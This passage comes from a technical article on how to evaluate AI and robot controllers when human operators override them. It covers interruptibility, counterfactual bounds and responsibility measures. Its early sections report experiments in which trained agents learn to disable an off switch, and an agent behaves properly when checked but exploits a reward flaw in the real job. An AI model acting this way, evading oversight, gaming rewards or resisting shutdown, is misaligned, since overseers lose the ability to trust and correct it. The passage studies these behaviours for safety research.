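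$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \bigl(1-g(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s) + g(s)\,\mu(a \mid s).$$

Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere before letting it act. It covers operators who react to recent progress, as the people in *Q-OIL* did, only if the state includes that progress.

Langlois and Everitt compared four learning rules on a small artificial task. The agent chooses between a real job and a simulated one, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. In either job, it can do the work properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the work properly earns 2 in the real job and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in the real job and 1 in the simulation. When the agent enters the real job, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor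 aborts the job and the agent gets −3.

Each rule produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards in this table follow from those policies and the rules of the task. The last column assumes that every rule finds the best policy when there is no supervisor.

| Learning rule | Supervisor present | Supervisor removed after training | No supervisor in training either |
|---|---|---|---|
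| Q-learning | −2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Virtual Sarsa | −2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Evolution strategies | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Q-learning doesn't account for the supervisor because its target doesn't contain $P_A$. It learns the policy that would be best if every chosen action took effect, and the supervisor aborts every real job. Virtual Sarsa behaves the same way because its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

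Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action that took effect. It learns that the real job ends badly, so it chooses the simulation. But if it lands in the real job anyway, it still tries to exploit the flaw, because it picks each action as though nobody would change it. Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and keep those that get the most reward, so they adapt to the supervisor completely. The resulting agent behaves properly in the simulation, passes the check and then exploits the flaw in the real job.

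*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributed the difference to whether a rule learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or a different one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but ignores overrides.

Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In another test, agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, while agents trained with the other two rules learned to disable it. But in a task where drinking whisky makes an agent's later actions partly random, the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents drank it and the others didn't. Drunkenness counts as an override in the model, so rules that ignore overrides also ignore the effects of drinking.

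The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which it can't do if an operator takes over at every red light. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether engineers could easily make all learning methods safely interruptible, particularly those that search directly for a good policy.

### Controllers trained with help and tested without it

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding. During training, a safety filter replaced each dangerous action a robot proposed with the nearest safe one. When the researchers removed the filter, robots trained with soft actor-critic, a common learning method, collided in 98% of episodes. The method had scored each dangerous proposal by the outcome of the safe action that replaced it, so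 it rated those proposals too highly.

Their own method learns from the actions that took effect, as Q-learning does in Langlois and Everitt's version. This isn't enough by itself, because the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so they never practice escaping them. The researchers therefore generated near-collisions artificially, computed the filter's response to each, and trained the robots to copy it. After this training, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without the filter, while robots that could observe the whole scene had collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes.

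*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) keeps the filter during training but also adjusts the reward to discourage actions that would trigger it. A humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with no filter running. In tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, robots trained this way collided in up to 44% of episodes when they sensed only their surroundings. However, Gadipudi and colleagues were comparing the method with their own, so they may not have achieved the best results it can produce.

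Help from people during training can improve unaided performance. In a driving study by Sygkounas and colleagues, people took over the steering at scheduled intervals, and their influence on the learning gradually faded to zero. In an unfamiliar environment, the resulting policy earned an average reward of 235 per episode, compared with 78 for a policy trained without human input. On the training roads the gap was much smaller, with averages of 859 and 762. The researchers trained the human-assisted policy with only two random seeds and the other with five, so chance could explain some of the difference.

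*FailPoint-X* (2026) reports evidence in the other direction. It tests vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, after further training on human takeovers. In an exploratory comparison from 437 ordinary starting positions, a version labelled Takeover-BC succeeded 14.0% of the time, and most of its failures were timeouts. (BC usually stands for behavioural cloning, or learning by imitation.) Versions labelled Base-restart and Demo-continue, which apparently hadn't learned from takeovers, succeeded 43.9% and 46.2% of the time. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so a policy that only imitates takeovers may get little practice at starting a task normally.

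A rescue can also teach the robot to repeat the mistake that prompted it. Suppose the robot is about to drop a cup, a person steps in, and the run succeeds. If training credits that success to every step, it reinforces the steps that led to the rescue. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) and *ReF-HIL* (2026) both describe this problem. An evaluator makes a similar error by crediting the original controller with the operator's successes, but here the error changes the controller.

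The first of these papers applies the run's result only to what the robot does after the person hands back control. *TORL-VLA* (2026) uses a different remedy. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), it prevents a success after a takeover from counting in favour of the actions before the takeover. In 165 situations just before takeovers, the trained policy chose actions that the method's critic rated higher than the robot's original ones. This suggests the robot was learning to avoid takeovers, but it is weak evidence of better driving or handling, because the same critic had guided the training.

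Some engineers want the controller to rely on overrides. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robot learns to cooperate with a safety filter that stays on after training. The robot's unaided value would show what happens if the filter fails, but not how well the robot performs in its intended use, with the filter on.

### People who expect backup

A driver who knows that the car can brake by itself may follow other cars more closely or look away for longer. Road-safety researchers call such changes behavioural adaptation. The driver's unaided performance then depends on what the driver believes about the system as well as on whether it is on.

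Suppose engineers switch off emergency braking on a random half of trips in a driving simulator. If they don't tell the drivers, the results show how often people who expect help would crash without it. If they tell the drivers, the results show how people drive when they know the system is off, although habits formed with it may persist. A driver model built on data from people who had the system has the same ambiguity.

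To choose interventions, Narayanan and colleagues assume that a chess player would play the same way with an assistant as without one. They acknowledge that the value of a move changes if more interventions may follow. This gives players a reason to change how they play, for instance by trying riskier attacks.

### Three versions of "unaided"

"Without overrides" can mean that overrides stop now, that the run has none from the start, or that training had none either. These three meanings can give different values, even for the earlier robot that sometimes gets into trouble halfway through a run. As before, it succeeds in 95% of trouble-free runs, and an operator guides it through the first half of the run in 50% of its runs, chosen at random.

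Now suppose an operator took over whenever the robot got into trouble during training, so the robot had little practice at recovering. A robot trained without an operator would get into trouble just as often but would succeed in 60% of those runs.

| When overrides stop | Runs in trouble at halfway | Success rate from trouble | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the run | 25% | 25% | 0.775 |
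| Before the run starts | 40% | 25% | 0.67 |
| Before training starts | 40% | 60% | 0.81 |

The value 0.775 is correct for deciding whether the operator can leave at the halfway point, and the unaided value, 0.67, is the relevant one for deciding whether to run the existing robot alone. Deciding how to train the next robot requires comparing 0.67 with 0.81. Training without overrides could also give the lowest of the three values, for example if the robot broke down before it had learned much.

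Engineers can't tell from one trained controller's logs how a controller trained without overrides would perform. They have to train such controllers and test them, preferably several times, because training results vary by chance. They can skip this if they know the learning rule is safely interruptible and training has gone on long enough, since overrides in training then make no lasting difference. In Langlois and Everitt's task, Q-learning earns 2.8 without the supervisor, whether or not the supervisor was there during training. Empirical Sarsa earns either 1.2 or 2.8, depending on whether the supervisor was there during training.

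### Whether the original objectives survived

To find out whether overrides during training changed a controller's objectives, engineers need to compare it with a controller trained without overrides. Switching overrides off now, or at the start of a run, shows only how the existing controller behaves after any such change.

Outcomes in that comparison can be equal even when the objectives differ. Without the supervisor, the agent trained by evolution strategies earns 2.7, almost as much as the 2.8 it would earn if the supervisor had never been there. Yet training under supervision has taught it to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real job. Similarly, on a day with no boxes to fetch, a warehouse robot that has learned to avoid going outside will sort as many boxes as one that hasn't.

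Different outcomes don't show that two controllers have different objectives either. The robot trained with an operator succeeds in 67% of runs and the one trained alone in 81%, but both may be trying to finish the task and differ only in how well they recover from trouble.

A better test uses situations in which different objectives would lead to different choices, such as a day when boxes are waiting outside. If the robot trained with shutdowns stays indoors and the other goes out, the shutdowns have changed the first robot's behaviour. It may now prefer sorting, or it may only expect someone to shut it down. If it goes back to fetching boxes after a few uninterrupted trips, it more likely expected a shutdown, although those trips also train it further.

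## Whether one particular run would have succeeded unaided

Even a perfect estimate of the unaided value doesn't determine what would have happened in any one run. Suppose a robot arm is holding a cup at an awkward angle. From this state, the operator succeeds 90% of the time and the original controller 60%, and a large randomized experiment has confirmed both figures. In one run, the operator took over in this state and succeeded. An investigator wants to know whether the original controller would have succeeded too.

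The operator's success is evidence about the run, so the original controller's chance of succeeding on it may not be 60%. Perhaps the cup was dry and easy to grip, which would have helped the original controller as well. The chance depends on how far the same luck affects both controllers, which we can't work out from the two success rates.

The two success rates do set limits. Let $b$ be the share of runs from this state in which both controllers would succeed. It is at most 0.6, because the original controller succeeds in only 60% of runs. It is at least 0.5, because the operator fails in only 10% of runs, so even if the original controller would succeed in all of those, its other successes would be in runs where the operator would succeed too. Given that the operator succeeded, the chance that the original controller would have done so is $b/0.9$, which is between 0.556 and 0.667. The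 probability that the override was needed is therefore between 0.333 and 0.444.

More trials would only confirm the 90% and 60% success rates. They wouldn't narrow the range, because no trial shows both controllers finishing the same run with the same luck.

### Inferring a run's luck

In a structural causal model of this run, the outcome is $Y = f(A, U)$, where $f$ is a fixed function, $A$ is 1 if the operator finishes the run and 0 if the original controller does, and $U$ is everything else that varies from run to run. Anyone who knew $U$ could work out how the run would end under either controller.

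Nobody knows $U$, but the run's outcome gives some information about it. Pearl's method uses that information in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Suppose that $U$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, that the operator succeeds if $U$ is at most 0.9, and that the original controller succeeds if $U$ is at most 0.6.

1. Abduction infers the chance factors from what happened. The operator succeeded, so $U$ is somewhere between 0 and 0.9.
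2. Action changes the controller, so $A$ becomes 0.
3. Prediction recomputes the outcome. The original controller succeeds if $U$ is at most 0.6, which has a probability of $0.6/0.9 = 0.667$.

Now suppose the original controller succeeds if $U$ is above 0.4 instead. Its success rate is still 60%, but the answer falls to $(0.9 - 0.4)/0.9 = 0.556$. If each controller has its own independent draw of $U$, the operator's success gives no information about whether the original controller would have succeeded, and the answer is 0.6.

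| How luck affects the two controllers | Chance of unaided success if the operator succeeded | Chance of unaided success if the operator failed | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same luck helps both | 0.667 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Each has separate luck | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Luck that helps one hurts the other, as far as possible | 0.556 | 1 | 0.6 |

All three models give the correct average, so checking the average can't show which one is right. The choice of model matters most when the operator took over and failed, which is when people are most likely to ask whether the override was a mistake. In that case, the original controller might have been certain to fail or certain to succeed, depending on which model is right.

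### The probability of necessity

The chance that a success would not have happened without the override is an example of what Pearl calls the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived limits on it for any cause and effect that either happen or don't. If $p_\mu$ is the operator's success rate in a given state and $p_\pi$ is the original controller's, the probability of necessity $N$ satisfies

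$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_\mu - p_\pi)}{p_\mu} \;\le\; N \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_\mu,\; 1 - p_\pi)}{p_\mu}.$$

With 0.9 and 0.6, this gives the same range of 0.333 to 0.444. The limits are sharp, meaning nobody can tighten them without further assumptions. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means the operator never fails a run that the original controller would have completed. It reduces the range to its lower end, 0.333.

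The range can be enough to settle a dispute. Civil courts often ask whether something was more probable than not, and here the override was probably not needed, whichever model is right. If the original controller's success rate were 40%, the range would be 0.556 to 0.667, and the override probably was needed. If it were between 45% and 55%, the range would include 0.5, and the success rates couldn't settle the matter. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned responsibility when an exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. With no confounding, doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least one half, so that rule is cautious.

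When the operator does better than the original controller, the range is at most $(1-p_\mu)/p_\mu$ wide. If the operator succeeds 99% of the time, the range is at most about one percentage point wide. For safety drivers who almost always avoid a crash, estimating $p_\pi$ is therefore the main difficulty, and the unknown link between the two controllers' luck matters much less.

The formula assumes that, within the given state, the decision to override had nothing to do with how the run would go. If the operator had unrecorded reasons, Tian and Pearl's other bounds can combine the log with an experiment that measures the unaided value:

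$$\frac{P(Y=1) - V_0}{P(A=1,\,Y=1)} \;\le\; N \;\le\; \frac{(1 - V_0) - P(A=0,\,Y=0)}{P(A=1,\,Y=1)}.$$

In the first constructed example, the operator took over 450 of the 1,000 runs and succeeded in 405, while 92.5 of the runs left alone failed. With an unaided value of 0.625, the probability that a randomly chosen successful override was needed lies between $0.2375/0.405 = 0.586$ and $0.2825/0.405 = 0.698$. With only the log or only the experiment, the range would be 0 to 1.

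Data about what made the runs different can narrow the bounds even when more data on averages would not. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower bounds from such measurements. If the log in the example records difficulty, the overall range narrows slightly, to between 0.593 and 0.698. The bounds for a particular run change much more. The probability that a successful override was needed is between 0.667 and 0.778 if the run was hard, but at most 0.056 if it was easy. Knowing part of the causal structure can also help, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

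An average effect can't tell us how many runs the overrides rescued and how many they spoiled. In the example, the overrides added 237.5 successes on balance. The success rates would be the same whether the operator rescued 240 runs and spoiled 2.5 or rescued 282.5 and spoiled 45.

### Fixing the answer with the Gumbel-max model

Monotonicity gives a single answer when a run can only succeed or fail. With more than two outcomes, an evaluator needs another assumption. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, illustrate why with four abstract outcomes, which could be four shelves where a robot might leave a parcel. The operator's chances of leaving it on shelves 1 to 4 are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and the original controller's are 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. The operator took over, and the parcel ended up on shelf 2.

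One model lays the shelves end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and draws a random point. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the point must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, because that is shelf 2's part of the operator's line. On the original controller's line, that range belongs to shelf 3. Changing the order to 1, 2, 4, 3 leaves the point in the same range, but the range now belongs to shelf 4 on the original controller's line. The models with these two orders fit any possible data on the two controllers equally well, yet they give different shelves for the parcel, each with certainty.

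Oberst and Sontag's solution is to require what they call counterfactual stability. Let $p_j$ be the probability of outcome $j$ under the operator and $p'_j$ its probability under the original controller. If outcome $i$ happened, outcome $j$ could have happened instead only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

Shelf 2 is equally likely under either controller, while shelf 3 is less likely under the original one. Stability therefore rules out shelf 3, since it would be odd if switching to the original controller moved the parcel to a shelf that the switch made less likely.

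The Gumbel-max model is one way to meet this condition. It adds a random number $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$ to $\log p_j$ for each outcome, where $u_j$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the outcome with the largest sum occurs. To answer a question about a past run, the evaluator draws many sets of these random numbers and keeps the sets that produce the recorded outcome under $p$. The evaluator then replaces $p$ with $p'$ and finds which outcome has the largest sum for each remaining set.

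| Model | Shelf 2 | Shelf 3 | Shelf 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Line in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 77% | 0% | 23% |

The second line model also satisfies stability in this example, so stability alone doesn't determine the answer. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish the Gumbel-max model from others that fit equally well. They recommend studying how much the answers depend on the choice of model.

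With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max model gives 0.667 for the robot arm. Its result seems reasonable after a successful override, but much less so after a failed one, where it is 0. Suppose a safety driver brakes hard for a shadow and a van hits the car from behind. If safety drivers have fewer collisions than the software in situations that look the same in the log, the Gumbel-max model implies that the software would certainly have had a collision too. The model therefore rules out the possibility that an operator who usually helps spoiled a run, but investigators often need to find out whether that happened.

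### The sepsis experiment

Oberst and Sontag mainly wanted to find faults in new policies. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, treated by a near-optimal policy that took a random action 5% of the time. They removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records and built a model of how patients respond to treatment from the remaining data. They derived a new treatment policy from that model.

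The new policy was worse than the original by design, but importance sampling and simulations with the learned model both suggested that it was better. Averaging the Gumbel-max answers gave a similarly optimistic result because those answers relied on the same flawed model.

The results for individual patients were more useful. For each patient, the researchers generated five versions of what would have happened under the new policy. About 10% of the patients had died in reality, but the most common outcome in their five versions was discharge from hospital. The researchers examined one of these patients closely and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick recovery because glucose wasn't one of its inputs.

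The Gumbel-max answer for this patient was probably wrong, but it led the researchers to the fault. An engineer could do the same with overridden runs by listing those in which the model estimates that the original controller would have succeeded, then asking the operators what they saw. The experiment supports using the model to choose cases for review, but gives no reason to trust its estimate for any one of them.

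### Bounds across all compatible models

An evaluator can calculate the highest and lowest answers that any compatible structural causal model gives, instead of choosing one model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives formulas for these limits at each step of a run. Earlier methods required solving an optimisation problem that grew exponentially with the number of states and actions.

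Lally and colleagues keep counterfactual stability and add their own version of monotonicity. Under monotonicity, an outcome that happened is at least as likely in the alternative run as in a fresh one, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't is no more likely. Together, these assumptions put the probability that the parcel would have ended up on shelf 2 between 50% and 100%, whereas stability alone allows anything from 0% to 100%. They say users can drop either assumption if an expert thinks it doesn't apply.

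The width of the ranges depends heavily on how random the task is. The average range for a single step was 8 percentage points wide in a simple navigation task where moves usually work as intended, and 55 points wide in a more random version of the same task. The two assumptions made only a modest difference. Without them, the average range in the more random version would have been 65 points wide.

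Uncertainty also builds up over a run. After an override, the operator and the original controller may soon be in different situations, and what happened in one may reveal little about the other. For example, suppose the operator's action could have led to either of two equally likely outcomes, and the original controller's action to either of two different outcomes, also equally likely. Even after we observe the operator's outcome, the probability of each of the original controller's outcomes in that run could be anywhere from 0 to 1. It is much easier to estimate whether an override prevented a collision two seconds later than whether the whole trip would have succeeded.

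Lally and colleagues also used their bounds to test conclusions drawn from the Gumbel-max model. For each of 100 recorded runs, they found the policy that would have done best according to Gumbel-max and another chosen to do well in the worst case, then scored each under the least favourable compatible model. In a sepsis task, the Gumbel-max policies averaged −85 and the worst-case policies 1,660. The worst-case policies were bound to do better because they were designed for this test, but the size of the gap shows how much a Gumbel-max conclusion can depend on an assumption that nobody can check. In the more predictable navigation task, the averages were much closer, at 304 and 346.

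These calculations assume that the evaluator knows the exact probability of each outcome. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), the same researchers allow for probabilities estimated from data. They tested this on the navigation task by using runs of a poor policy to estimate how a good one would have done. The good policy's true average score was 333.

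| Runs used to learn the probabilities | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

More data narrows the range at first, but it would still be 138 points wide if we knew the probabilities exactly, because we wouldn't know which structural causal model is right. Lally and colleagues also asked how many actions would have had to change to raise a run's score to a given level. Gumbel-max often gave too low a number, so someone relying on it could conclude that one different decision would have saved a run when the evidence doesn't guarantee that.

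### Language models with recorded randomness

A language model chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word, by a random draw. Engineers control the software that makes the draw, so they can record its randomness instead of inferring it. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) build the Gumbel-max method into the sampler and save the state of the random number generator at every token. The software then draws tokens by Gumbel-max, so using the method for this part of the run no longer requires an untestable assumption.

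In one illustration, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with fresh randomness, it thanks the user and asks for their favourite colour. With the original randomness, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the form of the first answer. Restarting with the same random seed doesn't reproduce the original randomness, because the model now begins partway through the text and each random number would apply to a different token than before.

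Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens at each step. Chatzi and colleagues' method can include this restriction, but the sampler may then violate stability. If nobody saved the random values, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer plausible ones from the text. This again assumes that the text came from a Gumbel-max sampler.

Holding the randomness fixed can still give a strange answer when the same token means different things in the two situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. If it had met a lion in the jungle instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. Reusing the randomness makes the agent more likely to choose option 2 there, although it had been cautious with the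 bear. The paper proposes classifying actions by meaning, for instance as cautious or bold, and carrying over the class instead of the token. The result then depends on which categories the evaluator chooses.

This matters for overrides because a correction often changes what the agent sees next. If an operator skips one screen of a form, "option 2" on the following screen may be a different choice. If the operator finished the run, the original controller made no random draws after the takeover, so there are none to reuse.

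### Fresh randomness or the same luck

If we restarted the robot arm many times from the moment of override, with new chance factors each time, it would succeed in 60% of runs. That is the right figure for deciding whether the original controller can work alone, because its future runs will also have new chance factors. Parbhoo and colleagues call this kind of evaluation prospective. Retrospective evaluation keeps the chance factors of the recorded case fixed.

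An agent's success rate over repeated restarts from a saved state is sometimes also the probability that it would have succeeded in that particular run. This is true when a supervisor finishes a task in Canale and Soulis's simulated shop. The shop has no randomness of its own, so the only random draws missing from the saved state are the agent's, which it hasn't yet made.

On a road, much of the relevant luck doesn't depend on who is driving. A patch of ice or a distracted driver in the next car would have been there either way. An investigator should keep such things fixed as far as the recordings allow and sample at random only what remains unknown, with probabilities updated to reflect what happened. The earlier calculation for emergency braking made this kind of update when it ruled out drivers who would already have reacted.

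Holding luck fixed is appropriate when somebody has to explain or compensate for a particular event. Oberst and Sontag give the example of medical malpractice, where a claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's mistake. In a dispute over an override, the evidence will often support only a range of answers, and after a failed override that range may be too wide to settle the dispute.

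Judging whether the operator was right to take over requires fresh randomness, even for a single run, because the operator couldn't know how the luck would turn out. If the operator had a 90% chance of success and the original controller had 60%, taking over was the better decision, even if the original controller would have succeeded that time.

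## Measures that divide responsibility between the controllers

Suppose a test car is heading for a stopped lorry, and the operator brakes and avoids a collision. The software would have braked 0.3 seconds later, and the car would still have stopped in time. Taking over may have been right, but it isn't obvious how much credit the operator should get for avoiding the collision.

Courts often start with the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The operator's braking fails this test because the software would have stopped the car anyway. The software never braked, so under this test neither controller's action caused the car to stop, even though it stopped because the operator pressed the brake.

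*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) discusses a well-known version of this puzzle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The paper suggests thinking of Suzy as a car's autopilot, Billy as the driver who oversees it, and the broken bottle as an injured pedestrian.

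### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a broader test for what they call actual causes. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies the latest version of the test to sequences of decisions. A cause can be one action or several, and it must meet three conditions.

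1. The actions and the outcome both happened.
2. Different actions would have led to a different outcome, if certain other actions had stayed as they really were.
3. The cause contains no unnecessary actions.

In the example, the software did not brake. If we hold that fixed and remove the operator's braking, the car hits the lorry. The operator's braking is therefore an actual cause of the car stopping in time.

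Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a degree of responsibility. For a single action that is an actual cause, the degree is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the action makes a difference. Here $k = 1$, because we have to stop the software from braking, so the operator gets 1/2. If a separate emergency system would also have stopped the car, $k$ would be 2 and the operator would get 1/3. An action that passes the but-for test gets 1, and an action that isn't part of any cause gets 0.

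The degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. If a crash happens only because the software misses a cyclist and the operator is looking away, each of them could have prevented it alone, so each has a degree of 1.

The degree of responsibility depends on how many backups would have worked, so an investigator has to know what the software would have done. If the software would have braked too late, the operator's degree of responsibility is 1 instead of 1/2.

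Blame also depends on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as the agent's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the agent considered possible before acting:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_u \Pr(u)\, d(u),$$

where $\Pr(u)$ is how likely the agent thought situation $u$ was, and $d(u)$ is the agent's degree of responsibility for the outcome in that situation. Suppose an operator leaves the software in charge and the car hits a barrier, which the operator could have steered around. The operator's degree of responsibility is 1. If the operator had thought there was a 95% chance that the software would avoid the barrier, the blame is only 0.05. An operator who had put that chance at 60% would get 0.4. Judged by their own beliefs, operators who trust the software blindly get almost no blame.

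### When agents respond to each other

Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that both tests can misidentify causes when agents react to earlier actions. The but-for test can be extended to find the smallest set of actions that would have changed the outcome had they been different. In the braking example, that set contains the operator's braking and the software's decision not to brake. The software would then share the credit for stopping the car because it did not brake.

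To avoid this, they count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the alternative run. The software did not brake when the car was already slowing down, but without the operator it would have detected the lorry approaching at full speed. They therefore treat its inaction as one of the conditions held fixed, which they call the contingency, and count only the operator's braking as the cause. The operator still gets 1/2, and the software gets 0.

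The Halpern–Pearl definition gives the wrong answer in another of their examples. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. Under their own definition, only the assassin's action is a cause, because a cause and its contingency can't contain a smaller cause that would be enough.

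#### Lowering one's own degree

They also worry that an agent can reduce its degree of responsibility by being ready to make more mistakes. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity. The assassin's degree of responsibility for the death is 1 if they would not have tried again, but only 1/2 if they would have used a second opportunity after passing up the first, because two actions would then have to change to save the victim. Similarly, software that would have made a fatal mistake twice could get a lower degree than software that would have made it once.

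The proposed solution ignores the agent's own actions when counting the contingency. The persistent assassin then gets a responsibility of 1 again. The operator in the braking example still gets 1/2, because the action held fixed there belongs to the software.

They also take every cause into account, whereas Chockler and Halpern use only the one that gives the agent the highest degree. For cause $c$, with a particular contingency and set of alternative actions, let $m_c$ be the number of the agent's actions in the cause. Let $k_c$ be the number of actions in the cause and contingency together, leaving out the agent's own actions in the contingency. The agent's degree is then

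$$\frac{\sum_c b_c\, m_c/k_c}{\sum_c b_c},$$

where the investigator chooses the weights $b_c$.

#### The card-game experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested these ideas on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. In each round, the players see a prize card and then all play a card at the same time. The team with the higher total wins the prize. Two agents with fixed strategies played against a pair whose moves were partly random, and the researchers looked for the causes of every game the agents failed to win.

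One game in which each agent had five cards ended in a 0–0 draw. The search found 19 combinations of cause, alternative cards and contingency that would have turned it into a win. The first agent could have won the game just by playing a different card in the first round, so its Chockler–Halpern degree is 1. The second agent could also have changed the result with its first card, but only if one later card had been fixed as well, so its degree is 1/2.

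If all 19 combinations count equally under the new formula, the first agent's degree of responsibility is 0.32 and the second agent's is 0.61. The second agent had more ways to change the result, and the later card that had to be fixed was usually its own. The two methods therefore rank the agents' responsibility differently, although both use the same game and list of causes.

The researchers then analysed 250 games, 50 for each hand size from four to eight cards. In at least half of the games with 12 decisions, the Halpern–Pearl definition included two or more actions that the agent would have chosen with different information in the alternative run, and the but-for test included three or more. The largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility from removing such errors in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the method. The researchers reported the largest changes to show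 how unfair the results could be.

The errors are departures from rules that Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed, and their definition satisfies those rules by design. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of definition matters, but it can't establish which definition is right.

### Searching for causes in longer runs

To look for causes, an investigator can leave each decision in a run to the agent or fix it to one of the possible actions, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the run. A run of 20 decisions with four possible actions each has $5^{20}$ combinations, or about 95 trillion. The 2022 experiment used short games and considered at most four actions at a time.

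Triantafyllou and Radanovic developed a faster method based on Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore promising moves without trying them all. Each branch of their tree adds another change to the run. The method uses the definition of a cause and the form of the Chockler–Halpern degree to rule out unnecessary branches. On three card games, it almost always approximated the exact degrees better than random search, brute-force search or simpler versions of itself with the same computing budget.

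A larger difficulty is that the investigator rarely knows all the chance factors in a run. Triantafyllou and Radanovic draw many sets of chance factors that fit the record, calculate the degrees of responsibility for each set and average them. If there was an 80% chance that the software would have braked in time for the lorry, the operator's average degree is $0.8 \times \tfrac12 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$. The probability of necessity ("Whether one particular run would have succeeded unaided") is only 0.2, because under that measure the operator gets no credit if the software would have braked.

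They found that when the record contains too little information about the chance factors, even unlimited computation may not give a good approximation. They also assume that chance works as in the Gumbel-max model, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that the choice of causal model can greatly affect which actions count as causes.

### Judging an AI by what it should have done

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) think responsibility should depend on the standard an AI system ought to meet, regardless of its actual beliefs or effects. They consider systems in which an AI makes the decisions it is confident about and passes the rest to a person.

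They first measure how blameworthy it is to use such a system at all. If $a$ is the shared system and $a'$ is leaving every decision to a person, the measure is

$$\delta(a,a') = \max\bigl\{0,\; P(\text{failure under } a) - P(\text{failure under } a')\bigr\}.$$

In the first constructed example, runs fail 13.75% of the time with both controllers and would fail 10% of the time if the operator controlled every run. The blameworthiness of sharing control is therefore 0.0375. Schölkopf and Jin multiply this by a discount between 0 and 1 to allow for the human effort saved. They don't fix a formula for the discount, so someone has to decide how many extra failures the saved effort is worth.

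Schölkopf and Jin call a failure inevitable if a person working alone would also have failed, and avoidable otherwise. The AI and whoever designed its system for requesting help are responsible for avoidable failures. The person is responsible for an inevitable failure if the AI asked for help. If it didn't ask, the AI and the designer are responsible, even though asking would have made no difference. Schölkopf and Jin accept that this may seem counterintuitive, but they want to hold the AI to the standard of always considering whether human help might reduce the risk.

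Suppose we treat the operator's takeovers in the constructed example as requests for help. The original controller failed in 92.5 of the runs it kept. The log doesn't record how many of these the operator would have completed, but we don't need that number under this rule, because the AI and its designer are responsible for all of them.

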